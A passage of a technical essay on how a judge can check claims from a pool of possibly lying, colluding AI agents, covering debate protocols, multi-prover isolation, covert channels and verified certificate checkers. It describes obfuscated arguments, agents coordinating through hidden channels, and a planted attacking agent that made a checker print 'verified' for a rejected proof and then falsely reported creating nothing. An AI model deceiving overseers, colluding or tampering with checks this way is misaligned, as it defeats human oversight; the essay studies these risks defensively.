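When Canetti and colleagues wrote this, the standard assumption was that 3SAT takes exponential time, meaning at least 2^(cn) for n variables and some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, AI systems at two companies refuted that assumption. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input. OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), up to a polynomial factor, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) in Computational Complexity. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation.

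The bound of 2^d for agents that can only question the models still holds, because its proof doesn't use 3SAT. The theorem about agents that can read the code also holds, because it only compares their work with the time that 3SAT takes, but it no longer shows that this work is exponential.

The honest agent doesn't need to do exponential work when the models are 3SAT formulas and all settings are equally likely. Both new algorithms can count a formula's solutions, which is what the agent needs for certifiable sampling. The number of settings on which two formulas differ is the number that satisfy the first, plus the number that satisfy the second, minus twice the number that satisfy both. Satisfying both is also a 3SAT problem, so the agent can calculate all three numbers in less than exponential time.

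The work could still be far more than polynomial. If the judge and the agents needed only polynomial time, the procedure would be a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT. Nobody has found one, and it would yield such an algorithm for every problem in NP.

An exponential bound may still hold for more complicated models. The same argument works if the models are arbitrary circuits. Rewriting a circuit as a 3SAT formula adds roughly one variable for every component, so a circuit with 50 inputs and a million components becomes a formula with about a million variables. The new algorithms are then no better than trying all 2⁵⁰ inputs. Computational Complexity gives a similar reason why OpenAI's algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem. The exponential bound for circuits now depends on the assumption that finding an input for which the circuit outputs "yes" takes exponential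 time in the number of inputs, which the October results do not refute.

In practice, the agents' work hasn't changed. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, which includes every input that fits in a computer. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the 3SAT solvers already in use.

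Agents can avoid exponential work when the models have a simple structure that the agents know. For example, if each model depends on only ten of its inputs, and the agents know which ten, they need to examine at most 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, however many inputs there are. Canetti and colleagues show that an honest agent can then complete its part of the procedure in polynomial time, and that the judge still does less work than it would alone.

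## Debate over human judgement between agents of limited power

The judge can settle a dispute over a program by running the step where the agents disagree, but a dispute over whether a contract is fair can come down to a clause that only a human can judge. Chen and colleagues explain that a single untrusted agent cannot, in general, prove such claims to the judge. Researchers therefore turned to agents that argue with each other.

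Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. The first agent says Alaska and the second says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The human hears only this line of argument, not the other points for or against either place.

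Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. This is true for agents with unlimited computing power, because they can always find the winning reply. Irving and colleagues left the question of whether it is true for real agents to be settled by experiment.

### False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In one example, a liar claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes of similar size. A standard test shows in under a second that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The liar divides the numbers from 2 up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The honest agent knows this but cannot tell which one, so it has to guess. If it guesses right, the liar divides that range into ten again. The honest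 agent would have to guess right about 300 times in a row to win.

This is an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe the same problem in 2020 debates, where people argued about physics questions in front of human judges. New rules had already stopped several other tricks, such as using a word ambiguously and settling on a meaning later. But for every physics question they were studying, Barnes and Christiano could construct a false argument whose flaw seemed impossible to find without checking every step.

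The recipe works for many subjects. The liar picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that otherwise has about a 50 percent chance of being true. It argues that this claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends each of these statements in the same way. At every step, the error could be in either statement.

The judge could refuse to believe any long argument that an opponent doubts, but liars would then doubt every true long argument, claiming, just as an honest opponent would, that it must contain an error they can't locate. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano think the judge could handle the prime number example, because the honest agent might explain that a proof about primality is much easier to check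 than a search for factors, but they found no such difference in the physics arguments.

Obfuscated arguments threaten every procedure that relies on one honest agent to win its disputes. Adding honest agents of the same ability would hardly help, since they couldn't find the flaw in such an argument either. Disputes about computations avoid this problem because both sides must follow an agreed program, whereas in a debate the liar chooses how to split the claim. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input among the things debate needs to work.

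Barnes and Christiano concluded that the judge can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would expose a flaw. Such checks work if the argument is short enough, or if it would take many flaws to make its conclusion wrong. Later protocols rely on one of these two conditions.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a debate protocol that prevents a dishonest agent from hiding a flaw in unstated parts of an argument. One agent, the defender, writes out its entire argument in steps that a human could judge. The other, the challenger, reads it and points to a step it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step, and the result decides the debate.

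If the argument has T steps, each honest agent needs time on the order of T log T, and the number of human answers does not grow with T. The honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, because it can check each step until it finds the false one.

This assumes that the agents can predict what a human would say about each step. People also disagree, so in a second version the defender states probabilities. Suppose the agents are reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The defender leaves out one study and says that three people in four would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the challenger objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and the defender wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires that changing each probability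 by a small amount δ changes the probability of the conclusion by at most Kδ. The number of human answers grows with K².

The main limitation is that the defender must be able to write out the whole argument. For a two-million-line program, the defender would have to explain how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. At 50 statements per line, that is 100 million statements. Agents might manage this, but some arguments are far longer. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often rely on concepts and experience that make their reasoning short, while an argument that a layperson could check step by step may be too long for anyone to write.

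### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the defender again splits claims into parts, but the challenger only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, instead of finding the false one.

1. The defender answers the question, and the challenger estimates the probability that the answer is "yes".
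2. The defender splits its claim into q parts.
3. The challenger estimates the probability that each part is true, and how the parts depend on one another.
4. The defender picks one part for the next round and says whether the challenger's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. After d rounds of splitting, a human judges the part that remains.

In each round, the defender earns points if the challenger's estimates for the parts do not fit its earlier estimate for the whole and the defender predicted the direction of the error. If the error is in the other direction, the defender loses points. In the last round, the human's answer replaces the challenger's new estimates.

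In the prime number example, the challenger can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and that each range has a 90 percent chance of containing none. The liar doesn't know where the factor is either. Whichever range it picks probably contains no factor, so the challenger's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the liar splits that range into ten, the challenger can give each new range a 99 percent chance of containing no factor, which shrinks the error to one point, so the liar earns very little.

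A dishonest challenger can use the same method against a true argument. Suppose a conclusion requires ten parts to be true, and all of them are. The challenger can claim that exactly one is false and give each part a 90 percent chance of being true. If that were so, the conclusion would certainly be false, although each estimate is off by only 10 points. An honest defender therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is stable with constant ρ if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are related. In the ten-part example, ρ is 10.

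The first version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected it in a revision dated July 2026.

If a true answer has no stable argument, an honest defender may fail to establish it, but a liar still gains little from defending a false one. Mathematical proofs are rarely stable, since one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

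The guarantee is weaker than the one for written-out arguments. It applies on average over many questions, so the defender may get a small fraction of them wrong. It also describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the challenger then chooses the best reply. A developer can approximate this in training by updating the challenger several times for each update to the defender.

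A judge facing unknown liars cannot count on having such a challenger. The proof shows that a good challenger exists for every defender, but its method of constructing one requires knowing the true answers. The challenger may also need much more computing power than the defender. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. The difficulty in those examples was distinguishing true arguments that depend on every step from false ones that look the same, and this protocol can reject both kinds.

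### Choosing a part at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimates with a random choice. Its protocol works for the same stable arguments, but its guarantee covers each individual question, whatever strategy the liar uses.

One example in the paper is a claim that is true if a majority of published papers support it. Suppose there are 600 papers, and the defender says that 400 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 300 papers support it, so the defender must be lying about at least 100 of the 400. A challenger who picks one of the 400 at random therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one the defender lied about, without reading any of them.

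If the defender says that only 301 papers support the claim, a single lie could create a false majority, and the challenger's chance falls to 1 in 301. The protocol lets the challenger win immediately by showing that an argument is this sensitive to errors.

Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity. A set of the defender's answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. We give each answer i a nonnegative weight tᵢ so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible total weight. It equals the stability constant in prover-estimator debate.

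For the 600 papers, we can give a weight of 1/100 to each of the 400 that supposedly support the claim and zero to the rest, for a total weight of 4. Every sensitive block includes at least 100 of those 400 papers, so its weights add up to at least 1. The 400 papers can be divided into four separate blocks of 100, each of which needs a weight of at least 1, so no smaller total is possible and ρ = 4.

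The challenger picks part i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the defender's conclusion is false, its false answers form a sensitive block, since correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. The weights tᵢ of the parts in this block add up to at least 1, so the challenger picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. For proofs with a single agent, Chen and colleagues require that a small fraction of wrong answers cannot change the result. This condition corresponds to giving every part the same weight. With 600 papers, equal weights would lower the chance of picking a false answer from 1 in 4 to 1 in 6.

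The defender may need to split the chosen part again, for example into claims about a paper's data and methods. The full protocol works like this:

1. The defender splits its claim into parts and answers each one. Its answers must support the claim under a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as a majority vote.
2. The challenger calculates ρ for these answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the defender loses.
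3. Otherwise, the challenger picks a part at random, using the weights, and the defender has to defend its answer to that part in the same way.
4. After d levels, a human judges the last part. The defender wins if its answer matches the human's.

At each level, a false claim leads to a false part with probability at least 1/ρ, so over d levels the defender loses with probability at least (1/ρ)^d. On the order of ρ^d debates are therefore enough to catch the lie. With ρ = 4 and five levels, each debate catches it with probability at least 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 debates catch it with 99 percent probability. Checking every part of an argument that splits into 600 parts at each level would take 600⁵ human answers, or about 78 trillion. An honest defender that can answer every part correctly never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject a claim.

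The protocol's advantage disappears when a conclusion depends on every part. If a program has 4,000 files and is clean only if each file is harmless, ρ is 4,000. A random choice is then no better than an ordinary spot check. The protocol therefore helps little with the claim that a program has no backdoor, unless the defender can find a more robust argument for it.

UK AISI expects most robust arguments to contain at least one fragile step, such as spelling out what a question means before gathering evidence. The agreed rule can also be misleading. If the 400 papers all use the same faulty data, a majority vote makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, and a low ρ does not reveal this.

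### Why better rules cannot reduce the cost much

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle can do much better on the same argument. If the fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, and the human questions at the end are all different, then a checker that is right with probability at least 1 − δ needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d queries, where d is the number of levels. For ρ = 4, five levels and an error of 1 percent, the minimum is about 1,000 queries.

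The four blocks of 100 papers show why. If a checker reads only one paper, at least one block has at most a 1/4 chance of being the one it reads from. If the papers in that block do not support the claim, the claim is false, but with probability at least 3/4 the checker sees exactly what it would see if the claim were true.

This limit applies to a pool with a trusted judge because the checker in the proof already combines the judge with an honest challenger. The checker also sees the whole argument and can question the defender without limit. By the same reasoning, additional honest challengers could split the queries but not reduce the total.

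The limit covers both the human's time and the questions that the challenger answers by predicting what the human would say. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could reduce the number of human answers to one, but the agents would then have to work through every part of the argument.

The proof allows the defender any strategy, so it also doesn't rule out a protocol that exploits a liar's limited computing power. Knowing more about human judgement than its answers to individual questions could help too. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind human judgement, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

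### From two debaters to a pool

These theorems cover one defender and one challenger. Extending them to our pool of ten agents, seven of them liars, is an inference that works better for some protocols than for others. In each case, as in the earlier disputes, the judge should reject an answer only when all its defenders have lost.

With written-out arguments, one honest agent is enough if it can challenge every false argument. Seven liars may give it seven arguments to read, which is 700 million statements in the earlier example. They gain no other advantage by working together, because the theorem already covers any opponent, including a team of seven, with unlimited computing power and any strategy.

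The random protocol doesn't need an honest challenger. The challenger only calculates weights and draws random numbers, so the judge could use an ordinary program instead, at least for simple rules such as a majority vote. False claims would then fail even if all ten agents were lying. Extra liars only slightly increase the number of debates needed. After 4,700 debates per claim, the chance that at least one of seven false claims survives is at most about 7 percent, and increasing the number to 6,700 brings it back down to 1 percent.

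Prover-estimator debate is harder to extend. Its challenger needs a strategy suited to the particular liar and enough computing power to match that liar, and seven liars can combine their computing power. In the discussion of the summary he wrote with Brown-Cohen, Irving wrote that a defender stronger than the challenger, or very different from it, could make arguments the challenger cannot handle. A weak honest agent that knows the right answer could therefore still lose to a strong liar.

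In the other two protocols, a stronger liar cannot defend a false claim any more easily, but the honest agent must still be able to read the liars' written-out arguments to the end, or to answer every part of a stable argument for the truth. If it cannot find such an argument, the judge can still reject the liars' false answers under the random protocol, but may never learn the true one.

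## No honest agent: questioning agents that cannot communicate

The judge can catch lies even if all ten agents are adversarial, as long as two of them cannot communicate while the judge questions them. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) compares this to questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The suspects may have prepared a joint alibi, but they cannot predict the questions, and neither can hear what the detective asks the other.

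In a multi-prover interactive proof, every prover may lie and has unlimited computing power. The provers may agree on any strategy beforehand, but once questioning starts, they cannot send each other messages or see each other's conversations with the judge. Refereed games, by contrast, tolerate collusion but need an honest agent.

### Two agents and a map

Suppose countries A, B and C all border one another, and two agents claim that two colours are enough to give every pair of neighbours different colours. The claim is false. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, analyse a test in which the judge asks each agent for the colour of one country. The judge picks one of six combinations at random:

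| Question to agent 1 | Question to agent 2 | The answers must |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | match |
| B | B | match |
| C | C | match |
| A | B | differ |
| B | C | differ |
| C | A | differ |

Neither agent knows the other's question, so each can only follow a list that gives one colour for each country. If the two lists differ on some country, the judge catches the agents when it asks both about that country. If the lists are the same, two neighbours have the same colour, and the judge catches the agents when it asks about those two. At least one of the six combinations of questions therefore exposes the lie, and the liars pass with probability at most 5/6. Choosing the lists at random doesn't help, because this limit holds for every pair of lists. The liars' chance of passing 25 rounds with fresh questions is about 1 percent.

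If the claim is true, as it would be for four countries in a ring, two honest agents can use the same colouring and always pass.

Lies are harder to catch on larger maps. If 101 countries form a ring, two colours are again too few, but the liars can confine the error to one border and pass 201 out of 202 rounds on average. The judge then needs about 930 rounds to reduce their chance of passing every round to 1 percent. On a map with exponentially many countries, this simple test would take far too long.

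### A proof too long to read

*Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (Babai, Fortnow and Lund, 1991) solved this problem with arithmetisation, the technique that Feige and Kilian later used for refereed games. The agents must extend their colouring to the values of a polynomial at many more points, so that a few random questions can expose even one bad border. The judge must also test whether the agents' values come from a polynomial. It is enough for the judge to establish that the values are close to those of a single polynomial, even though it cannot detect a few isolated changes.

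A polynomial-time judge can check true claims throughout NEXP by questioning two isolated provers, but only those in PSPACE by questioning one. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser had already shown in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that no number of provers can take the judge beyond NEXP. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that two provers can do whatever a larger number can, so a judge with ten isolated agents needs only two.

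Separating the agents forces liars to commit to their answers. A single agent can adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard. To prevent this, the judge can ask agent 1 all the questions, then ask agent 2 one of them, chosen at random. Agent 2 hears only that question, so its possible answers form a fixed table. If the judge asks agent 1 twenty questions and any answer differs from the table, the judge notices at least one time in 20. If all the answers match, the judge is in effect spot-checking a proof that the agents wrote in advance, and a false claim rarely survives that. After 90 rounds, the liars have at most about a 1 percent chance of passing. The table could have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, but the judge sees only twenty of them in each round.

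NEXP is provably larger than P, so the judge can check answers to some problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Nobody has proved this for a single prover, because P might still equal PSPACE. Nobody has proved that NEXP is larger than PSPACE either, although most complexity theorists believe it is.

Isolating the agents does not remove the difficulty with oracles such as human judgement. Fortnow and colleagues constructed an oracle for which the NEXP result fails, because a single exceptional answer from the oracle can make a claim false, and the judge is unlikely to ask about it. Their proof covers a trusted judge with isolated provers, so the limit applies here.

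### Restoring one agent instead of separating two

The judge can also keep an agent from remembering earlier questions by restoring the model's saved state before each new one. Guan and colleagues prove that this is as powerful as questioning several isolated provers. Any procedure for isolated provers works with one restored model, with the same chance of error.

Going the other way is less efficient. Suppose a procedure asks a restored model 50 questions and catches a false claim two times in three. With two isolated agents, the judge would ask the first all 50 questions and repeat one of them to the second. The proof then guarantees only a 1-in-75 chance of catching the false claim, so the judge would need many more runs.

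Guan and colleagues also tested their method on a computation whose result holds even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The computation shows a classifier up to 67 million partial views of a handwritten digit and reports whether most of its answers are, say, "5". At the largest size, the judge typically queried the classifier only 80 times, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. However, they concede that the judge could have estimated this majority without any prover by sampling about as many views, so the experiment measures how much work the method takes on a task that doesn't need it.

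### What counts as communication

Provers that can communicate freely are equivalent to a single prover, so the judge can again verify only problems in PSPACE. In the map test, an agent that knew both questions could always give matching answers for the same country and different answers for neighbours.

Prior agreement between the agents does not weaken the guarantee, which covers every strategy they could have prepared. Ben-Or and colleagues even let them share unlimited random numbers. Two copies of the same model with a common plan for deceiving the judge are therefore no more dangerous than two different models with a common plan. But the agents must not be able to predict the judge's questions. If both know how the judge's random number generator works and what number it started from, each can work out the other's question without communicating.

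The agents can defeat the map test if agent 1 can send agent 2 a single bit saying whether agent 1's question was about C. If agent 1's question was not about C, both agents answer red for A and C and blue for B. If it was, agent 1 answers red, and agent 2 answers red for C and blue for A. The agents then pass all six combinations.

The judge can protect itself against small leaks by using a test that liars would almost never pass without them. Instead of sending each other 10 bits, the liars could guess them, and they would be right one time in 1,024. Sending the bits can therefore multiply their chance of passing by at most 1,024, so a chance of one in a billion rises to at most about one in a million. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall, 2026) proves that for any polynomial limit on the number of leaked bits, there is a procedure that still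 covers all of NEXP. The judge's questions must be longer than the leak, since otherwise one agent could forward its question to the other.

The judge can also carry messages between agents by accident. If agent 1 mentions file 7 and the judge then asks agent 2 about file 7, agent 2 learns something about agent 1's answer. Crépeau and Yang (2017), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, report that some published protocols let provers communicate through the judge, which puts their soundness in doubt. Crépeau and Yang (2018), in *Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs*, call this problem contamination. The judge can avoid it by choosing all questions before hearing any answers. It should also fix the time of each question in advance, because otherwise agent 1 could signal agent 2 by answering late and delaying agent 2's question.

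Agents may communicate between rounds because the judge draws new questions for each round, as Babai and colleagues point out. Asking the questions for several rounds at once is riskier. In an example from Fortnow and colleagues, two agents each receive a random bit. An agent that receives 0 may keep it or change it to 1, and an agent that receives 1 must keep it. The agents pass if they end with different bits. They can pass one round half the time, so they would pass two separate rounds with probability 1/4.

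If each agent receives both its bits at once, it can keep them when both are 0 and otherwise change both to 1. The agents then pass both rounds whenever exactly one of them received two zeros, which happens with probability 3/8. *Two Prover Protocols* (Feige and Kilian, 1994) called the general effect of asking everything at once an outstanding open problem. Raz later proved that the liars' chance of passing every round still falls exponentially with the number of rounds, though it can fall more slowly than if the judge held the rounds one after another.

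### Entangled agents

Agents that cannot send messages can still coordinate if they share entangled particles, whose measurements give correlated results at any distance. In the test with three countries, Cleve and colleagues show that entanglement raises the liars' chance of passing a round from 83.3 to 93.3 percent. Their chance of passing 25 rounds rises from about 1 to 18 percent. *Experimental Quantum Advantage in the Odd-Cycle Game* (2024) describes a laboratory version of this test.

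In another test, two agents claim to have filled a three-by-three grid with zeros and ones so that every row has an even sum and every column an odd sum. This is impossible, because the total would have to be both even and odd. The judge asks one agent for a whole row or column and the other for one of the three entries in that row or column. The agents fail at least one time in 18 unless they share entanglement, in which case they always pass and more rounds do not help the judge.

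*A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers* (Ito and Vidick, 2012) showed that, with a suitable procedure, a judge can still check claims throughout NEXP when the provers share entanglement. Entanglement can also help honest provers. *MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) proved that two entangled provers can convince the judge of any correct "yes" answer to a question in RE, the class of questions for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in finite time, however long. One such question is whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can decide in general.

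According to *MIPco=coRE* (2025), a different mathematical model of entanglement leads to coRE, the class of problems for which a computer can confirm a "no" answer in finite time. AI agents on ordinary computers do not share entangled particles, so these theorems pose no immediate threat. They do show that forbidding messages is not a precise enough definition of isolation, because all three models forbid messages but lead to different classes (NEXP, RE and coRE).

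### One saboteur can block a true claim

Soundness holds for any mixture of honest and adversarial agents, because the theorem already allows every prover to lie, but completeness requires both provers to follow the procedure. For example, it is true that two colours are enough for the map with four countries in a ring, but one adversarial agent can make the judge reject this claim by giving the wrong colours. The judge cannot tell whether the claim was false or an agent sabotaged the test, so it should treat a failed test as an abstention.

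In our pool of three honest and seven adversarial agents, only three of the 45 pairs contain two honest agents. If the judge picks a pair at random, the adversarial agents can block a true claim 14 times out of 15.

The judge can do better by testing every pair and accepting the claim if any pair passes. It will then accept a true claim as long as two honest agents have agreed on a colouring. Liars get up to 45 attempts to pass with a false claim, but if each attempt succeeds with probability at most one in a million, the chance that the judge accepts a false claim is below one in 20,000. The judge must also isolate the other eight agents, since they could carry messages between the two it is questioning.

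If only one agent is honest, the judge can have it play both parts of an honest pair by restoring its saved state. The judge doesn't know which agent is honest, so it has to test all ten this way. If no agent is honest, the liars can block every true claim, but they can get a false one accepted only with small probability.

### Isolating AI agents

Physicists have used the speed of light to isolate provers. One experiment in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2020) placed the two provers 60 metres apart, a distance light takes 200 nanoseconds to cross. If both must answer within that time, neither prover's answer can depend on the question put to the other.

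The honest agents' positions also affect which claims the judge can check. In *Quantum Advantage in Proof Systems Without Entanglement*, Agaram, Spooner and Zheng consider a judge who asks questions from two stations at the same moment. If an honest agent sits beside each station, the judge can set a short deadline and check any claim in NEXP. If the honest agents sit halfway between the stations, the judge has to allow more time for their answers. A single liar at the midpoint could then hear both questions and answer them in time, so the judge can check claims only up to PSPACE.

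This method is far too demanding for today's AI agents. If an agent needs ten seconds to answer, the stations would have to be three million kilometres apart, about eight times the distance to the Moon.

The judge therefore has to rely on controlling the agents' computers. The agents must have no network connection to each other, no shared files or memory, and no access to records of each other's questions. Less obvious channels also matter, such as two agents on the same machine signaling to each other by slowing it down. A leak of even one bit per second adds up to 600 bits in ten minutes, which could multiply the liars' chance of passing by as much as 2⁶⁰⁰ unless the judge has designed the questions to withstand it.

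A judge who restores one agent to a saved state doesn't need to keep two agents separate, but must control the machine and restore everything the agent can read or change. Guan and colleagues include the agent's source of random numbers in the saved state. A judge who can reach a model only through another company's service must trust that company to restore it properly.

Isolation is hard to verify because the judge would have to rule out channels it may not have thought of. Asadi and colleagues note that perfect physical separation may be unrealistic and that devices may leak a little information in practice. The judge can't confirm isolation from the agents' answers either, because liars with a hidden channel can produce the same consistent answers as honest agents.

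The judge could test for a channel by asking two agents to defend a claim that it knows to be false, such as the one about three countries and two colours. Without a channel or advance knowledge of the questions, they would pass 100 rounds only about once in 80 million attempts, so passing would be strong evidence that the isolation had failed. But the judge learns little if they fail, because liars with a hidden channel can fail on purpose.

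## No honest agent and full collusion: proofs the judge can check alone

If the judge cannot rule out hidden channels, it has to assume that all ten agents may be adversarial and share everything they know. The pool then amounts to a single prover with the agents' combined skill and computing power. The judge cannot rely on what one agent reports about another, so it can accept only what it can check itself.

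The judge can safely accept some claims from any agent because they come with a certificate, which is evidence the judge can check without trusting its source. For example, the judge can check a solved sudoku no matter who filled it in, and an agent that claims an attack gets through a firewall can supply the attack for the judge to test.

### Certificates and their checkers

It is harder to certify that no attack exists. Security tools often turn the question into a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, so that every attack corresponds to a setting of the variables that meets them all. A program called a solver can display such a setting if one exists. Otherwise it has nothing to display, as Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, but it can write out a proof in very small steps that there is none. For example, no setting meets all four of the conditions "x or y",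 "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y".

1. If x were false, the first condition would make y true, which breaks the second. So x is true.
2. If x is true, the third condition makes y true, which breaks the fourth. So no setting works.

Philipp's tests included proofs of this kind up to 4.6 gigabytes long, so another program has to check them, and that program may have bugs. Philipp found errors in three existing proof checkers. One of them accepted a proof that a set of conditions had no solution, although the proof contained no reasoning and the conditions did have a solution.

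In November 2026, Philipp reported on AI agents that build checkers and prove them correct. The agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote about 45,000 lines for Isabelle, a proof assistant in which a small kernel checks every theorem, and 87,000 lines of Rust. For most kinds of certificate they wrote two separate checkers. A human reviewed only the specifications, which state what each checker must guarantee, and no human read the code or the proofs.

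The agents proved the Rust checkers correct with Verus, a tool that relies on the solver z3. To avoid trusting z3, Philipp had z3 write a certificate for each of its 3,726 answers about 20 Rust packages, including the checkers, and the new checkers accepted every certificate. The other packages were small examples from the same project, so this is weak evidence of how often the method would work on other people's code.

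The judge no longer has to trust the solvers or the agents' code, tests and reports, but it still has to trust:

- the Isabelle kernel and several compilers;
- the part of Verus that translates Rust code into logic, and its standard library;
- the programs that read the input and print the verdict;
- the tools that stop agents from changing a specification after review;
- the specifications.

Philipp also planted attacks in the system. The checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools around them had six gaps. For example, agents could not change a protected specification in an editor but could change it with a shell command. One attacking agent altered the code that prints the verdict so that it could print "verified" for a rejected proof, then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp closed the gaps, but the protective tools still run under the agents' user account, so an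 agent could deliberately disable them.

The specification is the greatest remaining risk because no tool can check whether it expresses what the judge wants. One specification in the project requires only that a checker never accept a false proof, so a checker that also sent a copy of its input to an attacker would meet it. Likewise, a proof that our two-million-line program meets its specification rules out only the backdoors that the specification excludes. Someone the judge trusts has to read that specification. The one in Philipp's project is about 5,000 lines long, ten times what our judge has time to read.

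### Checking a sum without adding it up

An interactive proof can establish claims whose written proofs would be too long to check. Suppose the pool claims to know how many settings of 50 yes-or-no variables satisfy a formula. There are about a quadrillion settings, but the judge can test the claim in 50 rounds with the sum-check protocol.

For example, take the formula "x or y", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The polynomial x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Its values over the four settings of x and y add up to 3. Suppose a liar claims that the total is 4.

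1. The judge asks for the sum over both values of y, with x left open. The correct answer is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The liar needs a total of 4, so it sends 2x + 1 instead.
2. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 5. The liar's polynomial gives 11, while the correct one gives 6. The liar now has to defend 11 as the sum over y when x is 5.
3. The judge asks for the polynomial in y. The correct one is 5 − 4y. The liar sends 5 + y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11.
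4. The judge picks a random number for y, say 7. The liar's polynomial gives 12. The judge works out x + y − xy itself, gets 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each random choice lets the liar escape detection with probability at most 1 in 101. Choosing from a much larger range makes that probability negligible. As a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* explains, the judge evaluates the original polynomial at only one point, however many variables it has.

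Shamir extended this method to every question in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. Asking whether the first player can win a game means asking "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a move…". For "every", the judge has the prover multiply the values at 0 and 1 instead of adding them. For "there is", the prover combines those values, a and b, into 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Extra rounds keep the degrees of the polynomials low. The judge can therefore learn from an entirely adversarial pool that the first player can win at generalized geography, if the pool is willing to prove it.

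### Provers with limited computing power

In Shamir's protocol, the prover may need exponential time. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) designed a proof in which the prover's work is only polynomial in the size of the computation. It treats the computation as layers of simple operations, each using the results of the layer below. The sum-check protocol turns a claim about the top layer into a claim about the next one down, and this repeats until the claim is about the input, which the judge can read. Apart from logarithmic factors, the judge's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers.

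This saves the judge a lot of work if the computation has few layers, as it does when many processors could share it, but saves nothing if each of a trillion steps depends on the one before.

Succinct arguments avoid this limit with cryptography. In Kilian's 1992 design, the prover writes out the computation in a code that spreads any error over a large part of the text. The prover then sends a single hash of the text, computed as a tree, and the judge asks to see the text at a few random places. A liar that could find two pieces of data with the same hash could change the text after hearing the questions, so a succinct argument is sound only against provers with limited computing power. ZKProof (2020) notes strong evidence that a proof that is sound against all provers cannot in general be much shorter than the witness for an NP claim.

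Adding more agents hardly helps a liar break the hash. With a good 256-bit hash, finding a match takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, and 10,000 agents sharing the work would each need about 2¹¹⁵. A faster algorithm for finding matches would be more dangerous than extra agents. Guan and colleagues point to the recent AI results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and to an algorithm that, if those results are correct, solves the elliptic-curve problem behind many digital signatures in less than exponential time. They doubt that oversight should rest on such unproven assumptions. Neither result gives a practical way to break hash functions, but an adversarial pool that found such a method would have strong reason to hide it.

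### When the computation consults an expert

All these proofs need the whole computation in mathematical form. In the sum-check example, the judge had to evaluate a polynomial at x = 5 and y = 7. Now suppose that x and y, each 0 or 1, pick out one of four clauses in a contract, and an expert says whether that clause is fair. The expert can judge all four clauses, but there is no clause for x = 5 and y = 7.

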